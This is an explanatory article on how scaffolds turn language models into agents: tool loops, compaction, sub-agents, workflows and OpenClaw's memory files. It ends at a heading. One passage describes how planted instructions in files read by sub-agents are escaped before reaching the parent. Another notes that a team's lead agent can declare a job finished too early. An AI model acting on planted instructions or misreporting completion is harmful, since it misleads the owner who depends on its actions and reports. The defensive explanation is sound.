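# Scaffolding frontier models into agent systems for individual users

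## What is an agent scaffold, and what does it add to a model?

An agent scaffold is the software around a general-purpose AI model that lets the model carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It gives the model instructions and tools, performs the actions the model requests, and calls the model again with the results. An agent is a model that a scaffold runs in this loop until the model stops requesting actions. Many engineers call a scaffold a "harness". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, gives an equation in which an agentic LLM (large language model) is an LLM plus a harness.

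Agents of this kind first spread among programmers. By December 2026 anyone could get a ready-made one with a $20 monthly subscription or run an open-source one on an old desktop computer. Some people ran half a dozen at once. How well that works depends on the model, the scaffold and how much attention the owner can spare.

### A model on its own

A language model turns text into text. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. Providers usually charge developers by the token. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account in one call. The window has to hold both the input and the output, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an OpenAI engineer's account of the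 company's coding agent.

The model keeps nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around the model resends the earlier messages with each call. Codex sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's servers have an option that avoids this, but Codex does not use it, partly so that it can serve customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data.

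A model alone cannot act either. If someone asks it to move a dentist appointment, it can only write an email for them to copy and send. To do more, the model needs tools, which are functions such as "search the calendar" or "open a web page" that the scaffold describes to it. A tool call is a structured text request in which the model names one of these functions and fills in the details. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between proposing an action and executing it, since the scaffold has to check the action and carry it out, and can also refuse.

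The same survey distinguishes agents from ordinary automation. A script that always presses the same three buttons on the dentist's website is not an agent, because it does not change what it does when the page shows no free slot.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose that on Saturday, 5 December 2026, someone sends a message from a phone: "Find my dentist appointment and move it to a morning the week after." The scaffold can use a calendar and a web browser.

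The scaffold begins by assembling a prompt, the full text that goes to the model. The prompt contains general instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's rules, facts such as today's date, and finally the user's message. The model has no information about the date or the existence of a calendar unless the scaffold includes it. The scaffold then calls the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. For a tool call, the scaffold checks whether the rules permit it, executes it, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. Handling the appointment this way might take six calls.

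| Call | What the model returns | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: search the calendar for "dentist" | Checks that the rules allow reading the calendar, runs the search, adds the result: Tuesday 8 December, 2 p.m. |
| 2 | Tool call: list free mornings from 14 to 18 December | Runs the search, adds the result: Tuesday and Wednesday |
| 3 | Tool call: open the practice's booking page | Opens the browser, signs in with a stored password, adds a description of the page, which shows a free slot on Wednesday at 9:30 |
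| 4 | Tool call: choose that slot and press "Confirm" | Holds the call back, sends the user a screenshot and waits; after a yes, presses the button and adds the confirmation page |
| 5 | Tool call: change the calendar entry | Checks the rules, makes the change, adds the result |
| 6 | Message: the appointment is now on Wednesday 16 December at 9:30 | Finds no tool call, delivers the message, saves the record and stops |

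The model chooses each next step, and the scaffold carries it out on the calendar or the booking page. Guo and colleagues divide the scaffold's work into six jobs, and even this small errand needs all of them. The scaffold turns a web page into something the model can process (observation), selects what goes into the prompt (context), decides whether to call the model again (control), presses the buttons (action), saves the record (state) and holds back the confirmation until the owner agrees (verification and governance).

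Only the fourth call could do harm, and how reliably the scaffold prevents that depends on where the rule against it is kept. The table assumes a scaffold that blocks the call in program code. A tutorial on the programming site freeCodeCamp builds an agent for household paperwork and instead puts the rule in a text file, which tells the agent never to click "Submit", "Pay" or "Confirm" without approval. The file becomes part of the prompt, so the rule holds only as long as the model follows it, and the tutorial overstates its strength by calling such rules hard boundaries. The program does enforce the tutorial's list of permitted tools, whatever the model returns. But the browser is on that list, so only the written rule stops the agent from clicking "Confirm" without approval.

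Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the user choose how often it stops for permission. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual mode asks before every file edit or shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), while in the automatic mode a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Claude Code also copies each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. This does not work for actions on remote systems, such as a dental booking, because the scaffold has no copy to restore once the practice has given Tuesday's slot to another patient.

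Connectors to outside services can weaken the protection further. Codex runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network. That sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, so a calendar connector would have to enforce its own limits.

The scaffold also handles messages from users who change their minds while the agent is working. If the user types "not Wednesday" while a tool is running, Claude Code adds the message to the conversation as soon as that tool finishes, before the model's next step. OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent in the freeCodeCamp tutorial, queues the messages in each conversation because processing two at once could produce conflicting actions.

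The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. Anthropic's *Agent loop* says it repeats "until the task is complete", but Bolin notes that the final message may instead be a question to the user. The basic loop also doesn't check whether the task was done, for example whether the dentist now expects the patient on Wednesday.

### Keeping the prompt within bounds

A task with six calls is short; Bolin writes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. Since every call includes the whole history, the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of calls. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *k*, the scaffold has sent *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens after *n* calls. With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, that is 45,000 tokens for six calls and 5.45 million for a hundred.

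Most of that is repetition. In the hundred-call example, only about 104,000 tokens are new. Prompt caching saves much of the computation, because the provider can reuse its earlier work if a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one. Scaffolds therefore add to the end of a prompt and avoid changing the beginning. When the user changes a permission in the middle of a conversation, Codex appends a new message and leaves the old instruction in place. An early version of Codex listed some outside tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to prevent a match.

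Caching doesn't stop the context window from filling up. Scaffolds usually handle this with compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. An instruction such as "never book me before nine", given two hours earlier, could be lost this way. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that Claude Code loads in every session.

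Scaffolds also limit how much text enters the context window. A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task, such as using a particular clinic's booking system. The prompt starts with only the skill's name and a short description, and the scaffold adds the full text when the model requests it. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for one part of the job, with its own context window. It could search a year of emails for the clinic's cancellation policy and return the answer in two sentences, so the emails would never enter the main agent's prompt.

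### From ReAct to personal agents

The loop goes back to ReAct (short for "reasoning" and "acting"), a 2022 method in which a model writes out some reasoning, takes an action and receives the result before reasoning again. In 2023 AutoGPT, an open-source program, brought the idea to hobbyists, who could type in a goal and have the program call the model repeatedly to pursue it. In their survey, Guo and colleagues describe how engineers in these years focused first on the wording of the prompt, then on what information to include with it, and then on the whole running system, including its tests and error recovery. More recently, developers have begun to train models directly for agent work. Guo and colleagues add that all these approaches are still in use.

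Coding agents made the loop an everyday tool in 2025, when Claude Code and Codex both appeared. Programming suits the loop well because an agent can use tests, which errands rarely have, to check each attempt quickly and fairly reliably. To fix a failing test, for example, the agent can run the test, read the error, edit the file and run the test again.

OpenClaw applied the same design to errands. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. According to *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained*, a study of the code by the blogger ppaolo, it began as a weekend script for relaying WhatsApp messages. By January it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, complained about the trademark, and Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. By early February it had more than 180,000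 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Stars are bookmarks, so they show curiosity better than use. Attendance at a San Francisco meetup on coding agents also grew, from about twenty developers in early January to more than 700 on 5 February, by which time the organisers had renamed it after OpenClaw. Later that month Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced a foundation to look after the project.

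OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine and connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack to a model of the owner's choice. Conversation records and tools stay on that machine, but prompts go to Anthropic, OpenAI or whichever company hosts the model. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, simplified installation and changed memory, skills and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). An October release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), added full backups.

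The large companies followed in the autumn with agents that need no installation. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, dates Meta's Muse to 8 September and a research preview of Anthropic's Claude Duet to 21 October. OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that every Dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, with a browser, and that over 4,000 apps can be linked to it. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. At first OpenAI limited them mostly to its more expensive plans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said one reason was that they use a lot of computing power, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*. On 2 December the company extended them to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month according to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents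 to users*.

The advertised tasks resemble the dentist example. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* mentions scheduling meetings and arranging travel. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. These examples come from the seller and don't show how often such errands succeed.

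### One person in every role

In a company, different people can decide what an agent should do, which systems it may enter, what it may cost and whether its work is good enough. Claude Code's permission settings support this division by letting an organisation set policies for everyone and leave the rest to personal preference. Someone who runs agents alone makes all four decisions, without an administrator to refuse a careless permission or a colleague to catch a bad result.

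In *My agent setup*, Arimura (2026) describes his system after about a month. He runs six agents on one small rented server to help with several products and a nonprofit. One handles his calendar and reminders, and the others cover site monitoring, programming, marketing, research and the server itself. He split the work mainly to limit access, so that agents that don't need his calendar or code can't damage them. He started with an Anthropic model, received a bill for metered use, and moved to a $100 OpenAI subscription. The freeCodeCamp tutorial, which uses older models, estimates that heavy use of a single agent costs roughly $3 to $5 a day.

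Reviewing the agents' work takes him more effort. Arimura had his marketing agent edit his post about the agents, then reversed most of its changes. He estimates that this took ten times as long as publishing the text with its mistakes. He is also still involved every time the monitoring agent investigates a fault on one of his sites. He expects to miss things as the volume grows, so each morning an agent goes through the previous day's conversations and sends him a numbered list of what got done and what needs his attention. The list comes from the agent that has full control of the server on which all six run.

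## How does one agent hand work to other agents?

Arimura chose and set up his six agents himself. A scaffold can also give an agent a tool for starting other agents, called sub-agents, while it works. The first agent, called the parent, describes the work in a tool call and gets back the sub-agent's report as the result. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI programming tools, found that coding agents widely supported sub-agents by March 2026.

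### One delegation, step by step

Suppose someone has a folder of 60 contracts, insurance policies and letters, and asks Claude Code which of them have a deadline in January. The main agent, called the parent, gives ten files to each of six sub-agents instead of opening all 60 itself.

The parent agent begins by writing each sub-agent a task message with the names of the ten files, the question and the form the answer should take. The sub-agent works from this message, without the conversation that led to it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gives the sub-agent a new context window containing its own instructions, a few facts such as the current folder, the task message and usually the user's file of standing rules. The sub-agent doesn't receive the files the parent has read or the skills it has loaded. If the user wrote "ignore everything about the old flat" ten minutes ago, the sub-agents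 will still list the old flat's deadlines unless the parent repeats the instruction. To save tokens, the built-in sub-agents for searching and planning don't receive the standing rules either, so the parent has to include any rule they need in the task message.

The scaffold also decides which tools the sub-agent gets. In Claude Code, a sub-agent inherits most of the parent's tools, but the user can write a definition file that allows only some of them, such as reading and searching, or that assigns a cheaper model. The scaffold always removes the tool for asking the user a question, so a sub-agent that can't tell whether a "review date" counts as a deadline has to choose. The parent learns of the doubt only if the sub-agent mentions it in its report.

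The sub-agent then runs in its own loop, by default in the background while the user keeps working with the parent. If it requests an action that needs permission, Claude Code shows the request in the main session with the sub-agent's name. An answer such as "allow for the rest of the session" also applies to the parent, so the options are worth reading carefully.

When the sub-agent finishes, the scaffold adds its final message to the parent's context as the report. Everything else the sub-agent read and wrote stays in a separate transcript, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default. Before adding the report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates an instruction from the scaffold, since one of the letters could contain such text. The scan adds a backslash to each imitation so that it reads as ordinary text, and a header above the report states that nothing in it carries the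 user's authority. Anthropic warns that the scan doesn't check whether the content is malicious. If the parent acts on a planted instruction, the remaining protection is the usual permission check on its tool calls.

### What delegation saves and what it loses

If each of the 60 files has 3,000 tokens, a parent that reads them all adds 180,000 tokens to its context. If the six sub-agents read them instead and each returns a 500-token report, the parent's context grows by only 3,000 tokens. The sub-agents still read 180,000 tokens in total, and the user either pays for those tokens or has them counted against a subscription's usage limit.

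Delegation reduces resent text because six short histories add up to less than one long one. The table uses the formula from the previous section, with a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and one file per call.

| Tokens | One agent | Six sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| File text read | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Added to the parent's context | 180,000 | 3,000 |
| First prompts, including the parent's | 5,000 | 35,000 |
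| Total sent, counting repeats | 5.8 million | 1.3 million |

The real saving is smaller than the last row suggests, because of prompt caching and because an agent can open several files in one step.

The smaller context may matter more than the tokens. OpenAI warns that a long session can become less reliable as logs and other intermediate output bury the useful information, even when the window is large. Parallel work also saves time, since three sub-agents working at once take roughly as long as one, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026). Whether the answers also improve depends on the task.

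Another possible benefit is narrower permissions, though the user has to set these up carefully. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewing sub-agent without editing tools, which can still change files through shell commands if it has shell access. Claude Code also ignores a sub-agent's stricter permission mode when the main conversation runs in one of the more permissive modes, so removing tools is more dependable than setting a mode. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature for developers, every agent has the same tools. OpenAI says its separate service for hosted agents gives sub-agents the parent's connections to outside services, along with the credentials.

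The main loss is information. Each sub-agent in the example reads 30,000 tokens and returns 500. Suppose one file is a gym contract that renews on 28 February and requires a month's notice to cancel. The sub-agent that reads it reports a deadline of 28 January. A letter in another sub-agent's batch extends the notice period to three months, so the deadline passed in November. The second sub-agent leaves the letter out of its report because it contains no date in January. The parent then gives the user the wrong deadline, and nothing in its context suggests a mistake. A single agent with both documents in its context could have noticed the conflict.

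Claude Code has two features that help with this. One is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation, so it would have the instruction about the old flat. A fork can reuse the parent's cached prompt, which makes it cheaper than a fresh sub-agent that needs the same background, but it also inherits everything irrelevant in the conversation. The other is resuming a finished sub-agent, which continues with its full history when the parent sends it a further question. The parent could ask which letters it left out, but only if someone thinks of that question.

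Anthropic recommends staying in one conversation when each step needs the full output of the previous one. When the stages are more separate, sub-agents can pass work to each other as files. For example, one sub-agent writes a specification to disk, and the next reads the whole document instead of the parent agent's summary.

### Sub-agents, teams and threads

So far the parent has acted as the orchestrator, which divides the work and collects the results. Other arrangements give part of that job to the workers or to a program.

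| Arrangement | What determines the next step | Where intermediate results stay |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | The parent, after each report | Details in each sub-agent's context, reports in the parent's |
| Team | The lead assigns tasks, or teammates claim them | Each teammate's context, a shared task list and messages |
| Message threads | The main agent, which can redirect running threads | Each thread's own context, with messages and summaries passing between them |
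| Dynamic workflow | A program that the model wrote beforehand | The program's variables |

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent that starts several teammates, each a full Claude Code session, and puts tasks on a shared list. A task can depend on others, and no agent can claim it until those are complete. A teammate that finishes one task takes the next available one. The scaffold locks a file during each claim so that two teammates can't take the same task.

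Teammates can also write to each other directly. The one with the gym's letter could ask whether anyone has the gym's contract, which the six sub-agents couldn't do. Like sub-agents, teammates don't receive the lead's conversation.

Teams are still experimental and off by default. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates, since each one adds token costs and coordination work. Teammates update the task list themselves and sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. The lead can also declare the job finished too early.

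OpenAI's arrangement resembles a set of conversations that the main agent keeps open. In the developer version that OpenAI documents, the main agent has the address "/root", and agents below it might have the addresses "/root/reviewer" and "/root/reviewer/tester". The model can take six actions: start an agent, send it a message, give it a follow-up task, wait for updates, interrupt an agent, or list all agents. A message waits in a queue without starting a new turn, while a follow-up task sets the agent working again. An interrupted agent keeps its context, so the main agent can redirect it without starting over.

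The blogger luna-shi found the same tree of named threads in Codex's source code. The main agent can keep working on its own part while the others run, and handle their results as they arrive. Users can open a thread to inspect the work, or ask Codex to redirect or stop it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's web sidebar shows what each sub-agent is doing but has no controls for stopping or adjusting an individual one. At most settings ChatGPT delegates only when the user asks, while its Ultra setting lets the model decide.

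Reconstructing what the agents told each other can be harder. On OpenAI's hosted service, the live record of a session shows when one agent starts or messages another, but it can omit the text sent between them. OpenAI also says a completed "create" or "wait" action doesn't mean the sub-agent has finished its task.

The difference between sub-agents and threads is shrinking. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Code's sub-agents could not communicate with one another. According to its current documentation, they can exchange messages if the parent agent has named them.

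### Dynamic workflows

When a model coordinates sub-agents turn by turn, their reports accumulate in its context. Nous Research's *Dynamic Workflow*, a set of instructions for the open-source agent Hermes, gives this as the reason a parent agent can manage only a handful of sub-agents. Hermes copies a solution from Claude Code, in which the model writes the plan as a program.

As Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains, the model writes a short script in the programming language JavaScript, and Claude Code runs it in the background. The script starts the agents and stores their results in variables. Only the final answer enters the parent's context. For the folder of contracts, the script could work like this:

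1. Start one agent to list the files.
2. Start an agent for each file, and require an answer with fixed fields: the company, any deadline and any change to an earlier agreement.
3. Group the answers by company.
4. For each company with more than one document, start an agent to check whether one document changes another.
5. Return the deadlines that fall in January.

This plan would group the gym's letter with its contract, because the second step covers changes as well as dates. An ordinary script does the grouping and uses no tokens. The script can't access the files, so an agent has to do any work that requires opening one.

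A script also needs to handle failures. If an agent stalls repeatedly or meets an error it can't recover from, the script can carry on with an empty result. Anthropic's sample script discards empty results. Here that would drop a contract from the list without telling the user, so a better script would count the answers and name the missing files. OpenAI's *Subagents*, an older guide, describes an experimental Codex feature with a safer default. The feature started one worker for each row of a spreadsheet file and marked the row with an error if its worker stopped without reporting.

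Claude Code runs up to 16 workflow agents at once by default and up to 1,000 in one run. When a group of agents match, it starts one up to five seconds before the others so that they can reuse its cached prompt. A run triggers a warning, but continues, if it has more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens. Claude Code also advises the model to plan for fewer than ten agents, or fewer than five on the Pro plan, so someone who wants one agent per file should ask for it. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* warns that workflows use meaningfully more tokens than an ordinary session, so the user could try the workflow on a few files first to estimate the cost.

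The script follows a plan the model made before any agent opened a document. If the first few files are unreadable scans, a parent agent that coordinates turn by turn can change its approach, but the script can respond only if the model included a branch for that case. The user can't give the script new information during a run either. A run pauses on its own only for permission requests and usage limits, so Anthropic recommends splitting the job into separate workflows if the user wants to approve one stage before the next.

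In return, the user can read the script before it runs, save it and use it again next January. Claude Code also stores each agent's result, so a stopped run doesn't have to start from the beginning. When the user restarts it, Claude Code reuses the agents' results in their original order until it reaches an agent that failed or whose prompt has changed. That agent and all later ones run again. If agents A, B, C and D started in that order and B failed, Claude Code keeps A's result and reruns the other three, even if C and D had finished. To make sure a restarted script makes the same calls, Claude Code blocks it from using the clock or random numbers.

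### Separate copies, merging and nesting

Several agents can safely read the same contracts, but if two edit the same file, one may overwrite the other's work. Claude Code can avoid this by giving each sub-agent a worktree, a separate working copy of a project made with the version-control program Git. Claude Code also blocks commands run from inside a worktree that would change the main copy. Teams don't have this protection, so Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* advises giving each teammate different files. On OpenAI's hosted service, all the agents in a session share one set of files, and OpenAI leaves the agents to coordinate their edits.

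Worktrees postpone conflicts between agents' edits until someone merges the copies. Claude Code's "/batch" command splits a large change among 5 to 30 sub-agents, each with its own worktree. Each sub-agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can inspect before accepting. Git can usually combine edits to different parts of a file and flags the ones that overlap. It doesn't detect changes that work separately but fail together, so the owner still has to test the combined result. Worktrees also separate only files, so two agents can still book the same dentist appointment.

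The main agent also has to merge the reports it receives. In a code-review example from OpenAI, three agents check for errors, security problems and missing tests, and the main agent has instructions to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings. It works from the reports, so it may have to open the files itself to settle a conflict.

Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, so their number can grow quickly. If a parent starts five, each of those starts five, and each of those does the same, there are 155 sub-agents in total. By default, Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation and 20 sub-agents running at once, with no limit on the total over a session. Codex used to allow only one layer. OpenAI explained that with more layers, a broad instruction to delegate could set off repeated rounds of new agents, increasing costs and waiting times. The current developer version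 has no fixed depth limit and allows three active sub-agents at a time by default, while the hosted service allows six. Limiting how many agents run at once slows spending but does not cap it.

Each layer also shortens what it receives from the layer below. In an interactive Claude Code session, only the top-level sub-agent's report reaches the main conversation, so a detail that a third-layer agent reports has to be included in two more summaries on the way up.

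## How does an agent remember from one session to the next?

An agent that works alone also loses details when the scaffold summarises its conversation, and the next session starts without that conversation. To carry anything over, the scaffold has to save it outside the model and put it back into a later prompt.

Suppose someone tells their OpenClaw agent in March, "Never book me anything before nine." Three stores could hold that sentence:

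- The current context is the text the model receives in its next call. The sentence stays there until compaction removes it or the session ends.
- The transcript is the saved record of the session. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, found that OpenClaw writes a separate transcript file for each session. The model has no access to it unless a tool searches it.
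- Persistent memory is a selection of information that the scaffold stores and puts back into later sessions.

An agent can therefore have a perfect record of the rule on disk and still book an appointment at eight.

### Compaction, step by step

OpenClaw's *Compaction behavior and settings* describes the procedure in enough detail to work through an example. For a model with a 200,000-token window, OpenClaw reserves 20,000 tokens for the summary and other housekeeping, so compaction starts when the context reaches 180,000. In this example, 15,000 of those 180,000 tokens are the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start) and 165,000 are conversation.

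1. OpenClaw runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important to its notes.
2. It keeps the latest 20,000 tokens of conversation unchanged. If the cut would separate a tool call from its result, it moves the cut.
3. It asks a model to summarise the older 145,000 tokens. If they exceed the limit for that request, the model gets a sample that favours the newest messages and the user's own.
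4. In its "safeguard" mode, it checks the summary for structure, unanswered requests and exact identifiers, and asks for a correction if any are missing.
5. It replaces the older messages with the summary.

If the summary is 3,000 tokens long, the next call contains 38,000 tokens, leaving room for 142,000 more before the next compaction. For windows smaller than 80,000 tokens, OpenClaw reserves a quarter of the window.

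Suppose the summary reads, "The user wants the dentist appointment moved; Wednesday has free slots." This describes the task correctly but omits the rule about nine o'clock. The check in the fourth step could miss the omission, because a standing rule is neither an unanswered request nor an identifier. OpenClaw also condenses the old summary again at each later compaction, so each new summary has to keep the rule. If each had a 95% chance of keeping it, the rule would have about a 60% chance of lasting through ten compactions.

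Compaction shortens only the conversation, so a rule in a file that OpenClaw inserts into the system prompt doesn't depend on the summary.

A scaffold can also save space without summarizing. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran the same coding tasks under two configurations of one scaffold, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6 in both. The control sent the full history with every call and stopped when it no longer fitted. The treatment began shortening old tool results once the prompt had filled half the context window. It left the four newest results whole and kept only the beginning and end of the others, cutting older results to shorter lengths. In one run, a result of 26,684 characters shrank to 512. The treatment did not shorten the user's messages, so it could not have dropped the nine o'clock rule.

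The main comparison used 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests, and gave each attempt eight minutes.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved by the control | Solved by the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The treatment helped most in the smallest window and made no difference in the largest. Three other models also solved more tasks with it at 20,480 tokens. Besides shortening, the treatment detected repeated failures and corrected a few predictable command problems, so the study can't show how much each part contributed. The control was weaker than a scaffold with compaction, since it stopped when the window was full. Lewis didn't test summaries. The result matters most to people who run a small model on their own computer, where memory limits the window.

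### OpenClaw's memory files

OpenClaw keeps most of its persistent memory in text files that the owner can open in any editor. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, Codex, Claude Code and Hermes also store memories as text files, and OpenClaw can import them.

| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | Every turn |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every turn |
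| USER.md | The owner's preferences and profile | Every turn, if OpenClaw trusts the file |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Every turn, if OpenClaw trusts the file |
| Daily notes, one file per date | Observations and details from the day's work | After a search, or on the first turn after a reset |
| DREAMS.md | A log of changes to memory, for the owner to review | Never automatically |

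Two smaller files hold the agent's name (IDENTITY.md) and the owner's notes about tools (TOOLS.md). OpenClaw's *System prompt* gives default limits of 12,000 characters per inserted file and 60,000 in total. If MEMORY.md is too long to fit, the model gets a shortened copy, and the rest stays on disk until the agent reads it.

Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* (February 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the agent itself opens SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and the daily notes, following instructions in AGENTS.md. The difference matters because models often leave such files unopened. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test in which coding agents opened a policy file in only 12 of 347 runs when given no reminder.

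Sub-agents receive fewer of these files. OpenClaw's documentation lists only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md for them. *OpenClaw Context Engineering*, which is based on a reading of the source code, also lists SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md and USER.md, but not MEMORY.md. If the nine o'clock rule is in MEMORY.md, a sub-agent that books a haircut won't have it unless the parent agent passes it on. The rule is safest in AGENTS.md, which both sources list.

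### Deciding what to write

During a session, the agent adds observations to the daily note. The owner can also ask it to save something directly to MEMORY.md or USER.md. Otherwise, OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* explains, a scheduled background process called "dreaming" selects which observations to move into those two files. A program first scores the candidates on factors such as how often searches have returned them, how many different queries found them and how recent they are. A model then merges duplicates and replaces outdated entries. If the new version of MEMORY.md would lose too many existing entries, the program rejects it and only adds to the old one.

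Dreaming ignores notes from sub-agents and scheduled runs, which would otherwise fill the memory with copies of routine instructions. It may also miss important facts that rarely come up. If the owner mentions a penicillin allergy once and no search ever returns it, the allergy may stay in that day's note, so asking the agent to save such facts is safer.

Models miss a lot when they choose what to save. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DyadMem*, gave 20 models the sessions from 3,065 generated conversation histories and compared what they saved with entries that human reviewers had checked. Open-weight models saved 15% of those entries on average and proprietary models 18%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saved 24%. These figures probably overstate the practical loss, because Kimi K3 saved only 19% of the entries but later answered 75% of the test questions correctly from its own memory, so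 many of the missing entries can't have been essential.

### Storing and finding memories

The simplest way to use stored memories is to insert a whole plain file into the prompt. No note is left out, but every call includes the entire file. Search keeps the prompt small by adding only the notes that match a query, but the right note may not match. A third approach lets the model manage its own memory with tools. MemGPT (Packer et al., 2023) introduced a version modelled on a computer's operating system, in which the model moves information between its context window and outside storage. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) classes MemGPT as an "agentic" memory system, in which the agent controls its own memory operations. Such an agent can save whatever seems useful at the time, but it also saves its poor choices directly to memory.

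OpenClaw combines all three. It inserts MEMORY.md, searches the daily notes and lets the agent write those notes. A program controls which notes can move into the permanent files.

Changes to a fact are a harder test of a memory system. Suppose the owner tells the agent in September to stop booking anything before ten. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested this kind of change in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A simulated user stated a fact in one session and revised it in another, and a later task required a tool call with the latest value. Without memory, the agent completed none of these tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three areas for GPT-4.1 mini, with roughly twenty tasks in each area.

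| Memory | Tasks completed with the latest value |
|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 95–100% |
| Search over earlier sessions | 35–70% |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 70–100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 75–100% |
| Fact store plus search | 50–80% |

Search did worst because it returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was current. Adding search to the fact store made the store's results worse by bringing back values it had overwritten. GPT-4.1 mini is an old model, but a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

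OpenClaw tries to avoid the problem by replacing outdated entries in its permanent files and favouring recent notes in searches. It multiplies a note's relevance and importance by a factor that halves every 30 days, so a six-month-old note keeps about 1/64 of its weight. This ranks September's rule above March's, but it also lowers the rank of old notes that are still true.

An agent usually has to realise that something is missing before it searches. Entries in MEMORY.md and USER.md can therefore carry trigger phrases such as "booking, appointment". When a message strongly matches any of these entries, OpenClaw inserts up to three of them without calling a model. If the message refers to an earlier conversation and nothing matches well, a sub-agent can search the older records.

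An agent may fail to use the right memory even when it is in the prompt. In Mishra and Mishra's tests of revised facts, search supplied the latest value in 55 cases, and the agent used it in 30. A human check suggested that the automatic measure missed some uses, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. OpenClaw's guidance is to write preferences as commands, such as "Never book before ten", instead of as observations about what the owner once said.

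### Correcting and deleting memories

When the rule changes from nine to ten, the agent should replace the old line. The models in *DyadMem* were poor at choosing which entries to delete. Open-weight models averaged 22 out of 100 and proprietary models averaged 30. The score falls when a model deletes an entry it should keep or keeps one it should delete.

The owner can correct MEMORY.md in a text editor, but according to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, this doesn't update the hash (a digital fingerprint) that OpenClaw stored when the agent last saved the file. The next time the agent changes the file with its editing tools, OpenClaw finds the mismatch, marks the whole file as untrusted and stops inserting it. Later edits by the agent don't restore the trust. Someone who corrects one line could find some days later that the agent seems to have forgotten everything in the file.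 The command "openclaw doctor" reports which files OpenClaw has excluded.

Deletion is also incomplete. The command "openclaw memory forget" deletes by session, not by individual fact, and removes the entries that OpenClaw traced to the chosen sessions, even if other sessions also contributed to them. The original transcripts remain, and paraphrases, handwritten notes and backups may too. An owner who wanted to erase every mention of a friend's illness would have to check all of those places.

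### What memory benchmarks measure

The two best-known benchmarks, LongMemEval and LoCoMo, test whether a system can answer questions about long conversation histories. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports scores of 95.6% and 93.6% for its own system and calls both benchmarks nearly saturated. But scores depend on the model as well as the memory system. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system reached only 65.6% on LongMemEval, using DeepSeek V4 Flash with its reasoning turned off.

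*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that systems that do well on conversational benchmarks don't necessarily do well when the agent has to act on what it remembers. *DyadMem* also tests memory through questions, but it measures a model's ability to use memories separately from its ability to build them. When the test supplied the right memories, the models answered between 79% and 96% of the questions correctly. When they had to save and find the memories themselves, open-weight models averaged 48% and proprietary models 57%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 96% to 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had saved the most, answered only 42% correctly, largely because it declined to answer another 42%.

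### Do instruction files help?

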